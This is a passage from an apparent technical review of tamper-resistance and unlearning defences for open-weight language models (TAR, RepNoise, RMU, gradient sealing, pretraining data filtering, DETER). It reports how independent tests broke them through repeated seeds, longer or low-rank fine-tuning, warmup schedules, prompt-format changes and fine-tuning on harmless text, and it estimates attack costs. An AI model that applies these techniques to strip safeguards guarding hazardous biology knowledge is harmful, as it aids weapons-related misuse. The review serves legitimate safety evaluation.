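For comparison, the team adapted Henderson and colleagues' method to Llama-3. The adapted version scored 50.6% on the biology questions after attacks, and its general knowledge was worse than TAR's even before the attacks. Because the method was designed for a different type of model, this result is better evidence about the choice of loss than about the original work.

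### TAR's published results

The team attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each, with 500 fine-tuning steps per attack and three random seeds. In the table, general knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazardous one.

| Subject | Model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
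| Biology | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The undefended model's biology knowledge, measured as its score above the 25% expected from guessing, is 45.5 points. After the attacks, the RMU model has 88% of that knowledge and the TAR model has 22%. No earlier method in the comparison resisted the attacks nearly as well as TAR while keeping the model usable.

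The defense causes a large loss of general knowledge, averaging 10.6 points across the three subjects. In the biology model, general knowledge fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of about 30% of the undefended model's margin above guessing. Cutting the weight on the tamper-resistance loss to a quarter kept general knowledge at 62.5%, but accuracy after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

Averaging over 26 attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one that works. Six complete successes and twenty complete failures would give an average accuracy of 35.5%, almost exactly TAR's figure for biology. The real results may not have split so neatly, but Tamirisa and colleagues describe accuracy as near chance after nearly all the attacks, so the few that worked must have recovered much of the lost accuracy. They acknowledge that TAR's robustness varied against low-rank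 fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside those used in its training. Both are ordinary choices in fine-tuning, and low-rank fine-tuning takes the fewest computing resources.

The 26 attacks resembled the simulated ones in other ways. Twenty trained only on the collection of hazardous biology text that the simulated attackers used, and only two used a collection that was not part of TAR's training. Only two of the 26 used low-rank fine-tuning.

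Attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence broke earlier versions of TAR. After the team added a 64-step attacker of this general kind to the simulation, accuracy under two such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The team fairly presents this as evidence that developers can patch TAR once they find a weakness. But a patch can't protect weights that have already been released, and the 44.9% average may better indicate how TAR would perform against an attack its developers hadn't thought of.

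The published figures already include some corrections. After outside researchers re-tested the first release, the team found hazardous text in its retain data and a bug that caused the test attacks to use data orders already used in training. The team retrained the models on clean data and fixed the bug. It then ran a 1,000-step attack five times, each with a different data order. The attacks made little progress in the first 500 steps, but results varied between runs after that.

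It is also unclear whether TAR removes hazardous knowledge. Where it kept that knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too, so the attacker was left with a damaged model. Deeb and Roger's test can't distinguish this damage from removal. The TAR paper argues that the damage falls on the attacker, but it can also hurt innocent users, who have to keep hazardous text out of their training data. Fine-tuning on clean data did work. Two passes over economics texts raised the biology model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its WMDP score rose by only two points.

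TAR did less well at protecting refusals, which the team tested separately. After both models were fine-tuned on harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama-3 model. The paper says that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it, and it doesn't present TAR as a complete solution for open weights.

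### Self-destruction and gradient sealing

SEAM (2025) trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful data also ruins its general abilities, leaving the attacker with nothing useful. Its developers tested it against fine-tuning with a range of learning rates and amounts of harmful data. This could deter an attacker who has only one copy, but anyone can download an open-weight model again and try another method.

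*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a simulated attack only to find where learning happens. The method aims to stop a model from acquiring a capability through later fine-tuning, including one it never had. Most unlearning methods change a model's outputs, but fine-tuning works through gradients, and two models with identical outputs can learn at very different speeds.

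The method targets gates, which are small components that control how much of a signal passes through a layer. In Llama and Qwen models, each gate takes a number $u$ and applies the function $\phi(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. The gradient that reaches the weights behind a gate is

$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

where $h$ is the input to the layer, $c$ depends on the rest of the network, and $\phi'(u)$ is the slope of the function at $u$. The slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$ but has a size of only about 0.05 at $u = -4$. If hazardous text makes $u$ strongly negative, the weights behind that gate barely change when someone trains on it.

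The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text and picks out the gates whose inputs rose most. Then the copy is no longer needed. Starting again from the original weights, the developer adds a loss that pushes the chosen inputs below a negative threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{seal} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; u - \tau)^2\right]$$

Two more losses suppress hazardous answers and preserve general ability. This method is much simpler than TAR's 750 rounds because the developer runs only one simulated attack and never has to improve on its outcome.

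Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method against attackers who fine-tuned all the weights, with one random seed and one learning rate for each model. For WMDP, they fine-tuned Zephyr-7B for 150 steps on the half of the hazardous text that the defender hadn't used. After 125 steps, the defended model scored 34.1% in biology and 30.2% in cybersecurity, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for the original model.

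The biology score is not clearly better than RMU's 34.8% in the same test, because a difference of less than a point is well within sampling error for 1,273 questions. Yet Łucki and colleagues had raised an RMU version of the same model to 61.6% by fine-tuning it on ten passages. The attack in this test left RMU nearly intact, so it was too weak to show whether the new method resists relearning.

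The results on TOFU's invented authors are a better test of prevention, because the models had never seen the facts the attacker was trying to teach them. In the more realistic version, the defender had ten facts about each author and the attacker had ten others. Models were scored on how much of each answer they could predict correctly, counting back from the end. After five passes over the attacker's data, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 12.4% with sealing and 16.3% without it. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without it, so sealing gave no protection. Sealing cut the Qwen score to 45.1% when the defender had the attacker's exact facts, but a developer will rarely know an attacker's data in advance.

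Measurements inside a smaller Qwen model suggest that the seal is only partial. Sealing reduced the average size of the slope at the chosen gates from 0.40 to 0.31, and only about 3% of those gates' inputs were below the threshold. Ten passes of fine-tuning brought the average back to 0.37, reversing about 70% of the change. None of the attackers used low-rank fine-tuning or targeted the sealed gates directly.

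## What independent tests found about tamper-resistance claims

The teams that built RepNoise and TAR also chose the attacks for their published tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google retested both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used the developers' released weights and kept mostly to attacks that the developers claimed their defences could withstand, so the attacker could only fine-tune. For TAR they tested the biology model, mainly its second release, which the TAR team had retrained after removing many biology-related passages contaminating its retain data.

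### Repeating the same attack

Fine-tuning normally shuffles its data, so two runs of the same attack see the examples in different orders and end with different weights. The code used to test RepNoise had shuffling turned off, so each attack could produce only one result. Qi and colleagues turned it on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so Rosati and colleagues had reported their results accurately. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The published test at the highest rate with 10,000 examples had shown a wide gap between the two models.

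TAR had the same problem. The team reran three 1,000-step attacks from TAR's evaluation, five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. In the new test, the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, while the undefended model scores about 70%. According to the study's preprint (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but a software library it relied on could cancel the shuffling or fix the order.

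An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a defence stops 70% of runs, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst outcome, because a defender can't choose the attacker's seed.

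Some of the disagreement over TAR is about attack length. When the developers ran a longer attack, the results after the first 500 steps were mixed, which is consistent with what the outside team found at 1,000 steps. But the main results in TAR's revised paper only cover attacks of up to 500 steps, even though an attacker has no reason to stop there.

### Better attack software

In a second experiment, the team kept the data and settings but ran the attacks with Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning software, which many people have used and debugged for years. Against RepNoise, the attacks worked more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Against TAR, they were also generally more stable and more successful.

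According to the preprint's appendix, the original attack code for RepNoise computed its loss on every token, including the question and the padding that fills out short examples, when it should have used only the answer. This error weakened the attack and probably accounts for part of RepNoise's apparent strength. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test defences with widely used attack code.

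They also found that 75.3% of the questions in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. To test whether this overlap affected the results, they built new sets with no overlap, containing up to 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions. After fine-tuning on the new attack examples, models with and without RepNoise did not differ significantly in harmfulness.

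### Why TAR resisted some attacks

TAR did make some attacks harder. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each step. In the attacks that TAR resisted best, the loss shot up within the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that the attack couldn't restore the model's abilities.

When training is unstable at the start, the routine remedy is to begin with very small steps and increase them gradually. One of TAR's original tests included a short phase of this kind, and the attack sometimes failed. When the outside team lengthened the phase and then reduced the step size smoothly, the attack succeeded consistently and needed no noticeable extra computing power.

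In designing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues switched to entropy to avoid this kind of early spike, but the released model still produces one under some settings. Much of the model's resistance may depend on the spike.

Low-rank fine-tuning also largely breaks TAR. The TAR paper reported this, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it. They object that the developers gave the result little weight when describing what TAR could withstand. They argue that developers who claim resistance to fine-tuning in general should search thoroughly through the available kinds of fine-tuning or narrow the claim.

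### Changing the form of the question

Qi and colleagues kept WMDP's usual scoring by answer letter but tested both plain questions and Llama-3's chat format, with and without a beginning-of-text marker. They report the following biology scores, all measured before any fine-tuning attack.

| Form of the question | Undefended model | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
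| Plain | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Plain, with opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format, with opening marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

One extra token raised the first release's accuracy from chance to almost 40%. Even the chat-format scores understate its knowledge, because in that format the model mostly answers in sentences, and its first token often isn't the letter of its final answer. When GPT-4o or human readers took the answer from the full reply, the first release scored above 45%.

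The second release scores close to chance in all four formats, so this weakness seems to be gone. Nobody can test every wording, but the team recommends trying at least a few reasonable ones before claiming that a model has unlearned something.

### Damage that MMLU missed

TAR's developers measured general knowledge with MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. Qi and colleagues added tests that require the model to write a response, and found much more damage to its abilities. They ran each test in two prompt formats and kept the better result, so the scores are more likely to overstate the model's abilities than understate them.

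| Test | Undefended model | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Harmful requests obeyed (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

TAR also weakened the model's refusals, perhaps because the extra training undid some of its earlier safety training. A developer who tested only for hazardous knowledge would have missed this.

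The second release did especially poorly on harmless biology questions. When asked what microbiology is, it produced a jumble of word fragments in several languages. The team asked each model 100 such questions and measured the answers' fluency by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower values mean more predictable text. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for TAR's first release and 16.4 for the second.

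This makes TAR's low WMDP score harder to interpret, because a model that can't define microbiology will do badly on questions about dangerous viruses whether or not its weights still contain the answers.

### Recovery from harmless text

To check whether the hazardous knowledge was still there, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on biology text from its retain set, which TAR was designed to preserve. The model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions largely recovered. In a similar test, a RepNoise model trained on 100 harmless questions and answers went back to answering many of the harmful questions it had refused.

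One weakness of the TAR result is that general biology text might help a model work out some of the answers. A result in the preprint's appendix avoids this objection. TAR's biology model had also lost accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and fine-tuning on biology text restored it under some settings and seeds. Biology papers are unlikely to teach a model how to read network traffic, so the cybersecurity knowledge had probably been in the weights all along. The biology model was never meant to lose that knowledge, so the result doesn't prove that the targeted knowledge survived too, but it shows that TAR's training can suppress knowledge without erasing it.

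The team advises caution about calling such methods "unlearning". If training on unrelated data restores a capability, the model probably never lost it.

### Averages and worst cases

TAR's main result for biology, 35.2% after attack, is an average over 26 attacks. Suppose that every attack either failed and left the score at 28.1%, where it was before, or succeeded completely and raised it to the undefended model's 70.5%. If $k$ attacks succeeded, then

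$$28.1 + \frac{k}{26}\,(70.5 - 28.1) = 35.2$$

which gives $k \approx 4.4$. About four complete breaks in 26 would fit the published average. (The earlier example with six breaks counted a failure as 25%.) This is arithmetic, not data, and the real attacks included partial successes.

The average also depends on which attacks the developer includes. The first version of the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, and Qi and colleagues object that this gave little weight to the two low-rank attacks, which worked best. Suppose, again purely as arithmetic, that low-rank attacks always succeed completely and all others fail. The average is then 31.1% if two of the 28 attacks are low-rank and 49.3% if 14 are, even though the model is the same.

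If $s(a)$ is the model's hazardous-knowledge score after attack $a$, and the developer tests attacks $a_1$ to $a_n$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i) \;\leq\; \max_i\, s(a_i) \;\leq\; \max_{a}\, s(a)$$

The average result across the tested attacks is no higher than the worst result among them, which is no higher than the worst result from any possible attack. People who release weights need to know the worst result from any possible attack, but nobody can measure it. Outside tests can raise the worst tested result towards it, but they can never show that the two are equal.

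### Tests across many methods

RepNoise and TAR may not be representative, so broader comparisons are useful. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or disturbing its activations. Each attack had to work on every question at once, so an attack was unlikely to succeed by supplying individual answers.

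They rated each method before the attacks with an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_u) - (U_0 - U_u)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

where $W_0$ and $W_u$ are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions before and after unlearning, and $U_0$ and $U_u$ are averages over three tests of general ability. A method scores 1 if it brings hazardous knowledge down to guessing and costs the model nothing else. The table shows five of the eight methods. ELM trains a model to respond as if it didn't know the subject, and representation rerouting pushes its activations on hazardous text away from their original direction.

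| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Models treated with the two methods that had the best unlearning scores regained almost all of the removed knowledge under tampering, so a good score before an attack is weak evidence of resistance to it. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

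TAR resisted the attacks best by far, at 36%, but its model could barely write. It scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, where the lowest possible score is 0.10 and the original model scored 0.78. Its scores before the attack match those of the release that Qi and colleagues raised above 60%, so both teams probably attacked the same model. If so, a suite of 11 attacks missed a weakness that Qi and colleagues exposed with fairly ordinary fine-tuning. A reader who saw only the comparison by Che and colleagues could easily have concluded that TAR's resistance was real and that its only problem was poor fluency.

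The study also tested whether developers can use tampering attacks to anticipate the effect of prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Such prompts can't be tested directly, so the researchers used the five prompt attacks, which the defences had not been trained against, as stand-ins. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with that of the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the prompt attacks did, which made it a conservative estimate. For all eight methods, the best tampering attack beat the best prompt attack.

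A company that keeps its weights private can test its model with a safety margin by fine-tuning a copy. If little hazardous knowledge returns, new prompts probably won't extract much either. Releasing the weights removes that margin, because the company should then expect attackers to tamper with them.

*TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), addresses the sensitivity to training settings by searching for settings that make the attacks strong. The team tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, running 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and attack. From each set of trials, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without such a limit, an attack can appear to succeed while severely damaging the model's general abilities. In one case, Qwen3-8B's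 score fell from 59% to 18%.

These tests concern refusals rather than unlearned knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about the removal of hazardous knowledge. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model gives specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The Llama model defended with TAR had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended version, but before any attack it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended version.

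Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves and attacked the results in the same way. The defences were mostly unsuccessful. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. This fits an observation they cite from Casper and colleagues that developers of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

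Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack, which had at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned its settings. The same tuned defences made little difference against the full-strength attack, where no model's harmfulness score fell below 0.82.

### One score for safety and usefulness

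TAR illustrates why a test of tamper resistance has to consider safety and usefulness together. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine them in one number and measure it during the attack as well as at the end. A defence that lasts for 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both models finish in the same state. At step $t$, the tamper resistance score is

$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)$$

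Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up the score over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\, dt$$

The researchers fine-tune the model for 500 steps and test it every 100. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages per step.

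The metric multiplies safety by capability at each step, before averaging, so that a model scores well only when it is safe and useful at the same time. A hypothetical model with safety 0.75 and capability 0.2 in the first half of an attack, then safety 0.3 and capability 0.7 in the second, would score 0.15 and 0.21, for an average of 0.18. Averaging safety and capability separately and then multiplying would give 0.24, even though the model was never both safe and useful.

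TAR scored lowest of 11 models, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. TAR's average safety was 0.917, but its capability was only 0.144. That safety score corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to produce a readable answer, which the test counted as safe.

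The measure is good at identifying models whose capability has been badly damaged, but less good at isolating tamper resistance. An undefended model that always answers half the hazardous questions correctly and has a capability of 0.7 scores 0.35. A model with a capability of 0.4 scores lower, at 0.30, even if its hazardous knowledge stays at the level of guessing throughout. The two highest-ranked models had none of the three added defences.

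Small differences in the ranking also mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per test, and changing one training setting moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022. This change is over four times the gap between Llama 3.1 and the best of the defended models, which scored 0.321.

### The defenders' replies

A developer who releases a model's weights can't change the defence in that copy afterwards, and an attacker can study it for as long as they like before choosing an attack. The defenders' replies are mostly reasonable, but they are weaker against an attacker who has this advantage.

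Most of Qi and colleagues' attacks on RepNoise and TAR stayed within the limits that the developers had set, and the defences still failed. Neither paper had claimed that its defence would stop every attacker. Both considered only fine-tuning attacks, and Rosati and colleagues warned that high learning rates defeat RepNoise. Qi and colleagues agree that claims should have limits of this kind, and compare them to the ratings on burglary-resistant safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

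Even an accurate limit on how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands protects released weights only if someone enforces it, and nobody can do that once an attacker has downloaded the model. Studies from 2026 have also defeated some of these safeguards without any fine-tuning. Bounded claims are more useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because it can restrict the data and the number of steps. They are also useful where honest users might weaken a safeguard by accident, and the *TamperBench* results for weakened attacks give this some support.

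Developers can patch particular weaknesses, as TAR's second release did by closing the gap that the chat format had exposed. However, that release also gave more garbled answers to harmless biology questions, and fine-tuning still broke its safeguards. Patches may well improve the next model, and a company can replace a closed model with the patched version, but anyone who downloaded the first TAR release can keep using it.

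The best reply is that making an attack take more work has value even if the attack eventually succeeds. Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may do this in some cases. In TAR's own tests, an attack that took fewer than 20 steps against a simpler unlearning method made little headway against TAR in 1,000, so the increase in computation could be large in relative terms, but it is still modest in absolute terms. The outside team ran each 1,000-step attack on four high-end graphics processors. Five such attempts total 5,000 steps, about a tenth of the 48,000 that TAR's developers used to simulate 750 attacks of 64 steps each when building the defence.

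That cost could discourage people with little money or skill, unless someone better equipped publishes a model with the safeguard removed. A state looking for weapons data could easily afford it.

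## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Most of the defences covered so far start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. With data filtering, developers instead remove hazardous documents from the training data before pretraining. They have to pay for a full pretraining run, but the finished model should contain no hazardous knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They filtered the data to keep out the kind of biology that WMDP tests.

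### Two stages of filtering

The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms. To compile the list, the team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and pick out terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a collection that also included general biology. The terms range from specific ones, such as "filoviruses", to broad ones, such as "bioinformatics". Any document with at least two of the terms goes on to the second stage. About nine in ten documents have fewer and go straight into the training data.

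The second stage is a classifier the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits long documents into chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk looks hazardous. The team set the threshold at an estimated probability of only about 1% because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through.

They built two filters from these stages. The strong filter removes every document that the word list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training, or about 34.5 million web pages, and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The weak filter also uses only the word list in the main phase, but it adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Even running both stages in both phases would add only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

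The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The filter therefore removes a lot of ordinary biology text and still lets a little hazardous text through.

### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues first had to deal with the fact that many WMDP answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they were shown only the options. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly. They also made a second version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers has the highest probability under the model as a continuation of the question. In other studies, some of the WMDP accuracy that an attack restores may therefore be skill at guessing.

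| Model | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they stay about ten points above chance, which could be because the questions still contain shortcuts or because the filter missed some documents. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage.

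Filtering might also have removed multiple-choice material and left the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them stayed the same.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set, which includes the papers behind the benchmark's questions. They made two passes over it, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and tried both full and low-rank fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which Che and colleagues tested. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences.

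A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text can uncover hidden knowledge of virology, but it can't teach much of it. When the team fine-tuned the models on such text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change.

The team also fine-tuned the models on 80,000 of the documents the classifier had rated most hazardous. The models learned less from these than from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The team expects the difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

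All the fine-tuning attacks used the same learning rate, though outside tests of TAR showed that such settings can matter a lot. A more carefully tuned attack might have taught the filtered models more.

Filtering works better for some things than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but not tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their review, citing studies in which filtering was durable when it covered whole fields of science or engineering but not when it covered narrower scientific topics. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters fail.

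### Answers supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it is given. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each, meant to be answerable by an expert from memory but by a non-expert only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This is a practical weakness, because many AI systems can search the web and read what they find.

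Circuit breaking helped here, since it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. But fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

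### Filtering single tokens

Filtering by whole document is crude. An article on hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, and the filter has to keep or reject the entire article. Models can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from short French passages in English documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology.

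To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which have a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the labels to neighbouring tokens to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

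If $m_i = 1$ for a medical token and 0 for any other, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i (1 - m_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

so the model gets no credit for predicting medical tokens. In the version called loss masking, it still reads them as context for later words. In the version called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it at all.

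Token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same increase in loss on medical text. Rathi and Radford's largest model with token removal did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models with token removal scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

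They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. With scale, attackers needed a smaller share of the original training data to undo each defence, and the share fell fastest for RMU.

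Token filtering depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

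### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, make further use of the removed documents. They also use medicine as a stand-in. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the top-ranked ones, amounting to 20% of all tokens, never enter ordinary training. The most medical quarter of that text becomes material for gradient ascent. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the wrong direction on it. In its simplest form the step is

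$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, B_F)$$

where $B_F$ is a batch of removed medical text, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ makes the step larger. For the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, $c$ was 3 and the model took about 1,260 of these steps. They add roughly 2% to the computing cost.

Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but when used during pretraining it beat six alternatives, including two based on entropy, in tests on a small model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training steps between the gradient ascent steps keep reinforcing useful predictions, while gradient ascent opposes only the medical ones.

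An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of training step. When the smallest model used one shared set instead, its loss on medical text rose by 11.0, compared with 0.5 for separate sets, so it appeared to have far less medical knowledge. Nearly all of the difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and sharing the averages also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

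To test resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. For each model, they used the learning rate at which it relearned fastest. The table gives the results for the 1.03-billion-parameter models. General loss is the difference from the unfiltered model's loss on ordinary text, measured before the attack.

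| Method | General loss | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | −0.02 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | +0.01 | 2.09 million | 20× |

RMU does better than document filtering in this table but worse in Rathi and Radford's study, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data. Their table therefore shows how much RMU adds to filtering, which is little.

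DETER delays relearning much longer than the other methods do, but it does not prevent it. Glarou and Jaggi state that the models trained with every method, including their own, reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss within the amount of fine-tuning they tested. They pretrained each model only once. They also tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning on PubMed, and a different attack might well need fewer tokens.

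### The cost of undoing DETER

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. For the largest DETER model, the attack therefore takes

$$6 \times (1.03 \times 10^9) \times (2.09 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100s, a high-end Nvidia processor, while pretraining their own models. At that speed, one H100 would finish in about 23 seconds. A real attack would take somewhat longer, because small jobs use the hardware less efficiently and the attacker has to find a good learning rate. But even a hundred attempts would take less than 40 minutes. By the same formula, undoing document filtering alone takes about one second.

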